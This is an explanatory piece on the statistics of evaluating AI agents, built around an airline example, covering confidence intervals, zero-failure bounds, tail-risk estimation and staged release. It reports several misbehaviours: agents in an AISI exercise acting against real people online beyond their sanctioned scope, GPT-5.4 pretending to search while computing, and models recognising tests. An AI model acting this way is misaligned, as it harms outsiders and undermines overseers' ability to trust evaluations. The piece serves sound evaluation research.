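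Comparing two agents on the same tasks gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them, because a hard task lowers both scores and the effect of its difficulty partly cancels out. The evaluator subtracts one agent's success rate from the other's on each task, then averages the differences. To draw a conclusion about new tasks, the evaluator should calculate the standard error from how much those differences vary between tasks.

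Researchers can easily report a smaller figure by mistake. When Milletarì and Kundu compared Qwen3.8-27B before and after training on the hotel company's tasks in Thinkingbox, its success rate rose from 53.4% to 62.7%, with standard errors of 3.3 and 3.5 points. They report a standard error of 1.1 points for the gain. Judging by the rest of their table, that figure includes only run-to-run variation, so it supports the claim that training helped on those 104 tasks but is probably too small for a claim about hotel requests in general.

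### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a number of tasks and runs chosen in advance. Checking the results along the way and stopping when they look good makes the usual statistics unreliable. If an evaluator compares two identical agents, tests for a difference at the 5% level after each fifth of the data, and stops as soon as one appears, they will find a difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%.

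*Don't Pass@k* proposes a more flexible rule: keep adding samples until the interval reaches a width the evaluator set beforehand. This is much safer than stopping at a favourable result, because an interval can be just as narrow around a low success rate as around a high one. However, intervals are narrowest when the observed success rate is near 0% or 100%, so an early lucky streak can end the test too soon. Requiring a minimum number of tasks guards against this.

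The rule also has to add runs on new tasks when repeating the same tasks can't narrow the margin enough. In the toy population, an evaluator with 20 tasks would still have a margin of about 12 points either way after unlimited repeats, and would have to draw more tasks to reduce it to 10.

### Putting an interval on the result

Most mistakes with confidence intervals come from treating every run as a separate task. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points when they grouped the runs by task, but only 2.5 points when they pooled all 400 runs. The pooled error kept shrinking as they added more runs of the same 20 tasks.

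There are two simple ways to keep the runs together. The evaluator can calculate one success rate per task, then treat those rates as the data. If s is their standard deviation, the interval is

average ± t × s/√M,

where t is 1.98 for 100 tasks, 2.09 for 20 and 2.78 for five. The multiplier is larger for few tasks because s is then a rough estimate.

The other way is a *task-cluster bootstrap*. A program draws M tasks at random from the test, allowing repeats, and takes all the runs of each task it draws. It calculates the average, repeats this thousands of times, and reports the range of the middle 95% of the averages. The program has to draw whole tasks, because redrawing individual runs makes the same error as pooling.

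Below are typical 95% margins for the toy population, always with 100 runs.

| Method | 100 tasks × 1 | 20 tasks × 5 | 5 tasks × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling all runs | ±9 points | ±9 points | ±9 points |
| One rate per task, with t | ±9 points | ±15 points | ±34 points |
| Task-cluster bootstrap (approximate) | ±9 points | ±13 points | ±22 points |

With 100 tasks, the choice of method hardly matters. With five, the pooled interval would contain the true average only a little more than half the time, although it is meant to do so 95% of the time. The bootstrap interval is also too narrow, because five tasks can't represent the variety of the population however often the program redraws them. A margin of 34 points is nearly useless, but it correctly reflects the uncertainty in a test of five tasks.

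If an evaluator writes ten versions of each of ten requests, the versions of each request will probably succeed or fail together. The safe choice is to treat each group of related tasks as one unit, which leaves ten units instead of 100.

The textbook interval can also fail for small samples with one run per task. If an agent completes 18 of 20 tasks, it gives 77% to 103%. The *Wilson interval*, which contains the true success rates compatible with the result, gives 70% to 97%. A perfect score of 20 out of 20 requires the zero-failure bounds in the next section. Intervals for small tests with several runs per task are less settled. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* lists validating its own intervals for repeated runs as missing work.

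### What hierarchical models add

A *hierarchical model* describes both how tasks differ and how runs of the same task vary. In a common version, the *beta-binomial*, each task has its own success probability, these probabilities follow a smooth curve called a beta distribution, and each run succeeds independently with its task's probability. Fitting the model estimates the curve and each task's probability together, so results on one task inform the estimates for the others.

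Suppose the agent fails all five runs of a task drawn from a population with the same average and variance as the toy population. The raw success rate is 0%, but the beta-binomial estimate is 11%, because few tasks in such a population are impossible. The estimate of 11% is better, since no task in the toy population has a success probability below 20%. But a model that assumed only two kinds of task, as in the toy population, would have given 20%, so the accuracy of a hierarchical model depends on its assumptions about how the tasks vary.

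Luettgau and colleagues developed HiBayES for evaluations with few data points, such as fewer than 20, where they consider conventional methods unreliable. They applied it to four models on the 165 GAIA tasks, with ten repeats per task in each setting. On most tasks, the models either passed every attempt or failed every attempt. A beta-binomial model predicted this pattern better than one that didn't allow for the extra variation, so they recommend the beta-binomial for agents.

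They also suggest that tasks with all passes or all failures have little diagnostic value, because such tasks hardly separate one model from another. An evaluator who wants a failure rate should still keep these tasks. If customers often send a request that the agent always fails, leaving it out will make the agent look more reliable than it is.

Their rule for declaring two models equivalent is harder to accept. It requires only that one model's interval lie entirely inside the other's, and a very small test produces an interval wide enough to contain almost any other. An airline that wants to show that a cheaper agent is as good as its current one should decide how large a difference it can tolerate, then check that the whole interval for the difference falls within that limit.

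In simulations and in tests of 22 AI models on three question-answering benchmarks, NIST found that a related kind of hierarchical statistical model can estimate generalized accuracy correctly and quantify the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler methods. The gain depends on further assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check. The statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In NIST's example, AI models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tests, but the average doesn't show how differently the results varied. Results on questions about small tables of data were more consistent for each question, but varied more from question to question, than results on questions about logical arguments.

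When a test has many tasks and the same number of runs for each, it is enough to calculate each task's success rate and a t interval from those rates, and the calculation is easy to check. A hierarchical model is worth the extra work when there are few tasks, when some tasks have many more runs than others, or when tasks fall into groups such as refunds and rebookings.

### Mistakes that make an agent look better

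Evaluators sometimes drop runs that crash, on the grounds that the agent never had a fair chance. Suppose 100 runs end in 60 successes, 25 failures and 15 crashes. Leaving out the crashes gives a success rate of 71%, while counting them as failures gives 60%. If the same crashes would happen in real use, 60% is the better forecast, because a customer whose request crashes gets no help. If only the test equipment was at fault, the evaluator can repeat the run, as long as the rule for repeating runs was set beforehand and applies regardless of what the agent had done before the crash. The report should give the number of crashes either way. Dropping crashed runs can also remove the hardest tasks, because these often take longer and so leave more time for a crash.

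Crashes can be hard to notice. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, searched a public collection of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of the 58 runs from one system (45%), the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software had then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Because the collection contained only failed runs, this percentage is a share of failures, not a crash rate. A grader that checks only the final answer would record such a run as an ordinary mistake, or as a success if the software's answer was right.

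Stopping at the first success is a less obvious error. If an agent has a 20% chance of completing a task, and the evaluator repeats the task until the agent succeeds, then dividing one success by the number of attempts gives an estimate that averages 40%. Counting the task as passed inflates the estimate even more. In the toy population, allowing up to five attempts per task and recording whether any succeeded would give 75%. That is the agent's pass@5, while its chance of succeeding on a single run is 35%.

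Reporting the best of several sweeps has a similar effect. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study averaged 23.9% over ten sweeps, and its best sweep reached 26.4%. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of ten sweeps will be about 2.3 points above the average, so a developer who compares their best of ten with a rival's single sweep can expect to lead by about 2.3 points even if the two agents are identical.

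## What test runs can show about rare failures and changed conditions

Suppose the airline tests its agent on 300 randomly drawn requests and finds no failures. The true failure rate is probably above zero, but the airline can calculate how high it could be before finding no failures in 300 requests would be surprising.

If the agent fails at rate q and the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − q)^n. The evaluator rules out every q for which that chance is below 5%. The highest remaining rate solves (1 − q)^n = 0.05, so with 95% confidence

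q < 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 20 runs the bound is 13.9%, so an agent with a perfect score on 20 tasks might still fail about one request in seven. The table shows how many runs without a failure it takes to support stronger claims.

| Claimed failure rate | Runs needed, all without failure | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| Under 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
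| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| Under one in a million | about 3 million | 1 |

The last column gives the worst case, and the true number could be far lower. A single failure in 299 runs raises the bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. Showing the 99.999% accuracy that Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan mention for high-stakes work would take about 300,000 runs without a failure.

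The formula assumes that each run uses a separate, randomly drawn task. If the evaluator runs 20 tasks 15 times each, the safe bound is the one for 20 runs, not 300. If an agent always fails one kind of request that makes up 1% of the total, there is an 82% chance that none of the 20 tasks is of that kind, however many times each is run. The bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles.

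A clean record is also weak evidence that a long period without failures will follow. Under Laplace's rule, an agent with n clean runs has a chance of (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) of completing the next m without failure. After 300 clean runs, the chance is about 50% for another 300 and about 9% for another 3,000.

### What engineers concluded about ultra-reliable software

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall requirements that some safety-critical software fail less than once in a billion hours. By the formula above, demonstrating this would take three billion hours of failure-free testing, or about 340,000 years on one machine. In their original paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), they observed that developers of the most critical software usually didn't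 rigorously demonstrate that it met such requirements.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that statistical methods can't measure reliability at this level. They considered two workarounds and found that neither solves the problem. Reliability growth models, which predict future failures from the way failures become less frequent as engineers fix bugs, still require too much testing. The other workaround is to write several versions of a program separately, so that one can take over when another fails. If two versions each fail independently once in 30,000 hours, they will fail together about once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli found that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates. Showing directly that joint failures are that rare would take the same billions of hours.

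The same difficulty arises if an airline uses one agent to check another. Multiplying their error rates is valid only if the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's, which is doubtful when both use the same model.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, but acknowledges that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. To claim more than testing can show, assessors have to combine it with other evidence, such as how engineers built the system. An airline that can tolerate one wrong booking in 1,000 needs only about 3,000 runs without an error, but it could not use test runs alone to show that its agent will never send a customer's data to a stranger.

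### Ten runs out of 122

When failures occur, the evaluator can estimate a failure rate but may still not know what the rate applies to. *Incident Report*, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet that targeted real people or organisations. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

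Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If all the runs were comparable and independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 4.5% to 14.4%, but splitting the count by model shows that the runs were not comparable.

| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | below 7% |

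The 8% therefore depends on how often the institute ran each model. It would have been 21% with Mythos 5 alone and about 1% without it. The last row pools five models, so it is even less informative about any one of them.

The runs weren't independent either. One agent left accounts and other material online, which later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions AISI counted came from a single sustained effort. Ten affected runs are therefore weaker evidence than ten separate incidents, and even the interval for Mythos 5 is too narrow.

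The settings were also deliberately permissive. The institute gave the agents open internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and didn't tell them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the exercise only by going beyond the intended scope. The public can't use the models in this configuration, so the 8% is not an estimate of how often they would act this way for customers. The runs do prove that the behaviour is possible even without a faulty prompt, since some agents acted this way when they had the instructions they needed.

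The count also depended on someone looking for the behaviour. The institute searched all the logs only after security staff noticed unusual data traffic. A grader that checked only whether the agent solved the exercise would have missed the problem.

### Testing where failures are likely

An evaluator can find more failures by choosing harder cases. Suppose 1% of the airline's requests are disrupted group journeys, and the agent fails on 5% of those. A random sample of 1,000 requests would include about ten such journeys, and the agent would probably handle all of them correctly. If the evaluator tests 500 disrupted group journeys, the agent will fail on about 25. Since these journeys make up only 1% of requests, failures on them add about 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

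If the remaining 500 runs, which cover the other 99% of requests, all succeed, the upper bound on the failure rate for these ordinary requests is 0.6%, 12 times what the group journeys contribute. Testing more difficult cases therefore measures a known weakness well, but it can support a claim that the overall failure rate is low only if the evaluator has other reasons to think that ordinary requests almost never fail.

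*Importance sampling* applies the same idea to a model's random choice of words. The evaluator alters the model to make failures more common, then gives each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. With k samples from the altered model,

estimated failure rate = (1/k) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures,

where p(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x, and q(x) is the probability that the altered one does. Suppose the altered model fails in 50 of 500 samples, and the original was 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those outputs. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or one in 10,000.

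Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tried this on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. They adjusted each model's internal activations to make it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most likely token, but 74% at least once in 10,000 random samples. Because the researchers checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, the comparison can't confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

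Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, estimated the probabilities of events as rare as one in a billion by training altered versions of two small models. They chose events whose probabilities they could establish independently, such as whether a particular token appeared. For events rarer than one in ten million, the smaller model's estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value in 95% of repeated attempts. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not one in a million from one in ten million.

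The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model rarely fails in one of the ways the original can. Suppose the original model has two ways of failing, each with a probability of one in a million. The altered model fails in the first way half the time, but is no more likely than the original to fail in the second. In 1,000 samples, the evaluator will see about 500 failures of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. The estimate will be about one in a million, half the true rate, and will hardly change if the evaluator repeats the test. In the rare test where a failure of the second kind appears, the estimate will jump to about one in 1,000.

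Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. It is likely to be worse for agents, because the weight is the product of one ratio for each token the model writes, and small differences build up over a long run. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies from models that don't reason before answering. Their method also needs a judge that recognises the failure and access to the model's parameters, which an airline renting a hosted model doesn't have.

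Both methods estimate the failure rate for one fixed input, and that rate can change greatly with the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 versions of each request without trying to make them more likely to draw a harmful answer. For one request, Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst version.

In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) vary the input instead and need only the model's replies. Their software scores how severe each reply is, keeps the prompts with the worst replies, generates similar prompts that do at least as badly, and repeats. If it keeps the worst tenth three times, the remaining prompts represent the worst one in 1,000. They used this method to estimate how often 12 models produce extremely long replies, and also tested ten of the models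 for repetitive replies. Some estimates took as few as 200 evaluations.

This works when a failure is a matter of degree, as with reply length. But an agent may give no sign that it is close to cancelling the wrong ticket. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating their probabilities as rates in real use.

### Extrapolating from the worst inputs

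An evaluator who has tested 1,000 inputs might want to know how bad the worst of 100,000 would be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic, estimate this from the ten most failure-prone inputs in the test. They first measure each input's probability of producing the unwanted behaviour. If p_n is the level that one input in n reaches or exceeds, their forecast assumes that

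−log(−log p_n) = a + b × log n

for large n. They fit a and b to the ten highest probabilities and extend the line. For example, if one input in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.001%, and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%, the line predicts at least 1.6% for one in 10,000 and 8.3% for one in 100,000.

The researchers tested the method mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, that share fell to 72%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the inputs. Underestimates matter most because they make a model look safer than it is.

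These forecasts assume that real inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, and that the ten worst test inputs already follow the pattern that holds for rarer, worse ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts are sensitive to which ten happen to be in the test. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, but they checked it on at most 1,000 times as many queries as were in the test.

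Angell and colleagues later estimated the chance of any harmful answer, rather than of that single sentence. They randomly assigned 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to a test group and used the other 70% to stand in for real use. The test group gave good predictions of the chance of meeting a very failure-prone request in the larger group. But this was an easier test, because the larger group was only a little over twice the size and both groups contained versions of the same 309 requests.

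### From the test to real use

A bound or forecast applies to the airline's customers only if the test resembles their use of the agent. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) checked this at OpenAI by comparing a new model's predicted behaviour with its behaviour after release. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next reply, and used graders to count 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, they applied the same graders to real conversations with the new model.

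Across three releases, the predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000 replies, compared with a predicted 1.7. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's was about as accurate overall as these predictions, because many rates hardly changed.

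Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the real system, not from changes in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the real system, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues caution that this may not hold if a new model has new abilities or tools. Their simulation can also miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

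A change in the mix of tasks can greatly increase an agent's failure rate, even if the agent itself stays the same. Suppose an airline's agent fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests and 5% of disruption-related requests. If 1% of requests are disruption-related, the overall failure rate is about 0.15%. If a storm raises that share to 30%, the overall rate rises to about 1.6%.

Updates change the agent itself, even if the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the typical misbehaviour rate varied more during a single model's deployment than from one model to the next, though changes to the model's instructions may explain some of that variation.

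An agent can also change without an update, because its actions have lasting side effects. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that hold less well for agents. Among them are the assumptions that the system's behaviour repeats, that its objectives stay the same, and that old evidence still applies to it. But an agent that keeps notes or memories is somewhat different from the system that the evaluator tested a week ago.

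The zero-failure bound depends on this stability because it uses one failure rate for all test runs and later uses. Resetting the agent before each run keeps the test runs independent, but it means the evaluator measures a fresh agent, while customers may deal with one that has accumulated months of notes. An evaluator who expects the deployed agent to keep its memory should also test it with a realistic history.

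*Correlated failures* may not affect the average rate but can make the damage much worse. If an airline's agent handles 1,000 requests a day with a failure rate of 0.1%, and failures are independent, about one request fails each day. If the agent instead works perfectly except on one day in 1,000, when a bad tool update makes every copy fail, the average is the same, but the airline sees no failures for years and then 1,000 in a day. A test of 3,000 runs on an ordinary day would not reveal this risk.

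Agents may behave differently when they detect a test, and tests are often easy to detect. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete logs and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the logs from each type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. This shows that the model can recognise a test when asked, but it doesn't show whether the model does so while working. There is some evidence that it does, because its reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

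If an agent is more careful during tests, the bound on its failure rate will be too low, and more test runs won't correct it. The bound can also be too high, because an agent that thinks the people in a test aren't real might do things it would otherwise avoid. The AI Security Institute couldn't establish how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

More realistic tests reduce this problem. When OpenAI's researchers started from real conversations, all three of their measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real use. They also had a language model simulate the tools in coding work. When the simulator had the original log, the code, examples of past tool responses and other aids, another model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

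### What staged release, monitoring and retesting can repair

Some of the missing evidence can come only from real use. Richard and colleagues argue that the decision to deploy an agent should therefore remain open, with staged release, monitoring and new baseline tests as the agent changes.

The airline could start with 300 real requests and have staff check every one. If none fails, it could extend the agent to the next 3,000, and then to 30,000. After a clean first stage, the bound on the failure rate is 1%, so the airline should expect no more than about 30 failures in the second. If that stage is also clean, the bound falls to about 0.1%, and the airline should again expect no more than about 30 failures in the third. Because the agent is handling real requests with real tools, the airline no longer has to assume that a test resembles them. But it has to choose the early requests at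 random, because if it started with the easiest, they would not resemble the later ones.

Monitoring can reveal when the failure rate changes. Suppose the normal rate is 0.1%, and the airline raises an alarm whenever it finds five or more failures in a batch of 1,000 requests. If the rate rises to 1%, the next 1,000 requests will trigger the alarm 97% of the time. If the rate stays normal, about 0.4% of batches will trigger a false alarm. By the time the alarm goes off, several customers have already had a bad result.

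Unsanctioned behaviour in the AI Security Institute's runs began on 25 July, but the institute did not notice the unusual traffic until 28 July. It then stopped the runs within about an hour. The alert came from general security monitoring, and the institute now plans to watch evaluations as they run.

Retesting deals with changes the airline knows about. Richard and colleagues recommend setting conditions under which old evidence expires and making someone responsible for what remains uncertain. The airline might decide that its test results expire when the provider changes the model, when its own staff change a tool or policy, or after three months. It could then run the old and new versions on the same tasks, along with recent requests that the earlier test didn't cover. Comparing forecasts with real results, as OpenAI did, also shows which parts of a test need improving.

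All of this assumes that the airline can detect failures and tolerate the ones it finds. It can correct a few dozen wrong bookings, but it can't take back a customer's private data once the agent has disclosed it. If even one failure would be unacceptable, the airline shouldn't rely on the agent's record. It can instead deny the agent access to the data or require a person to approve the action.
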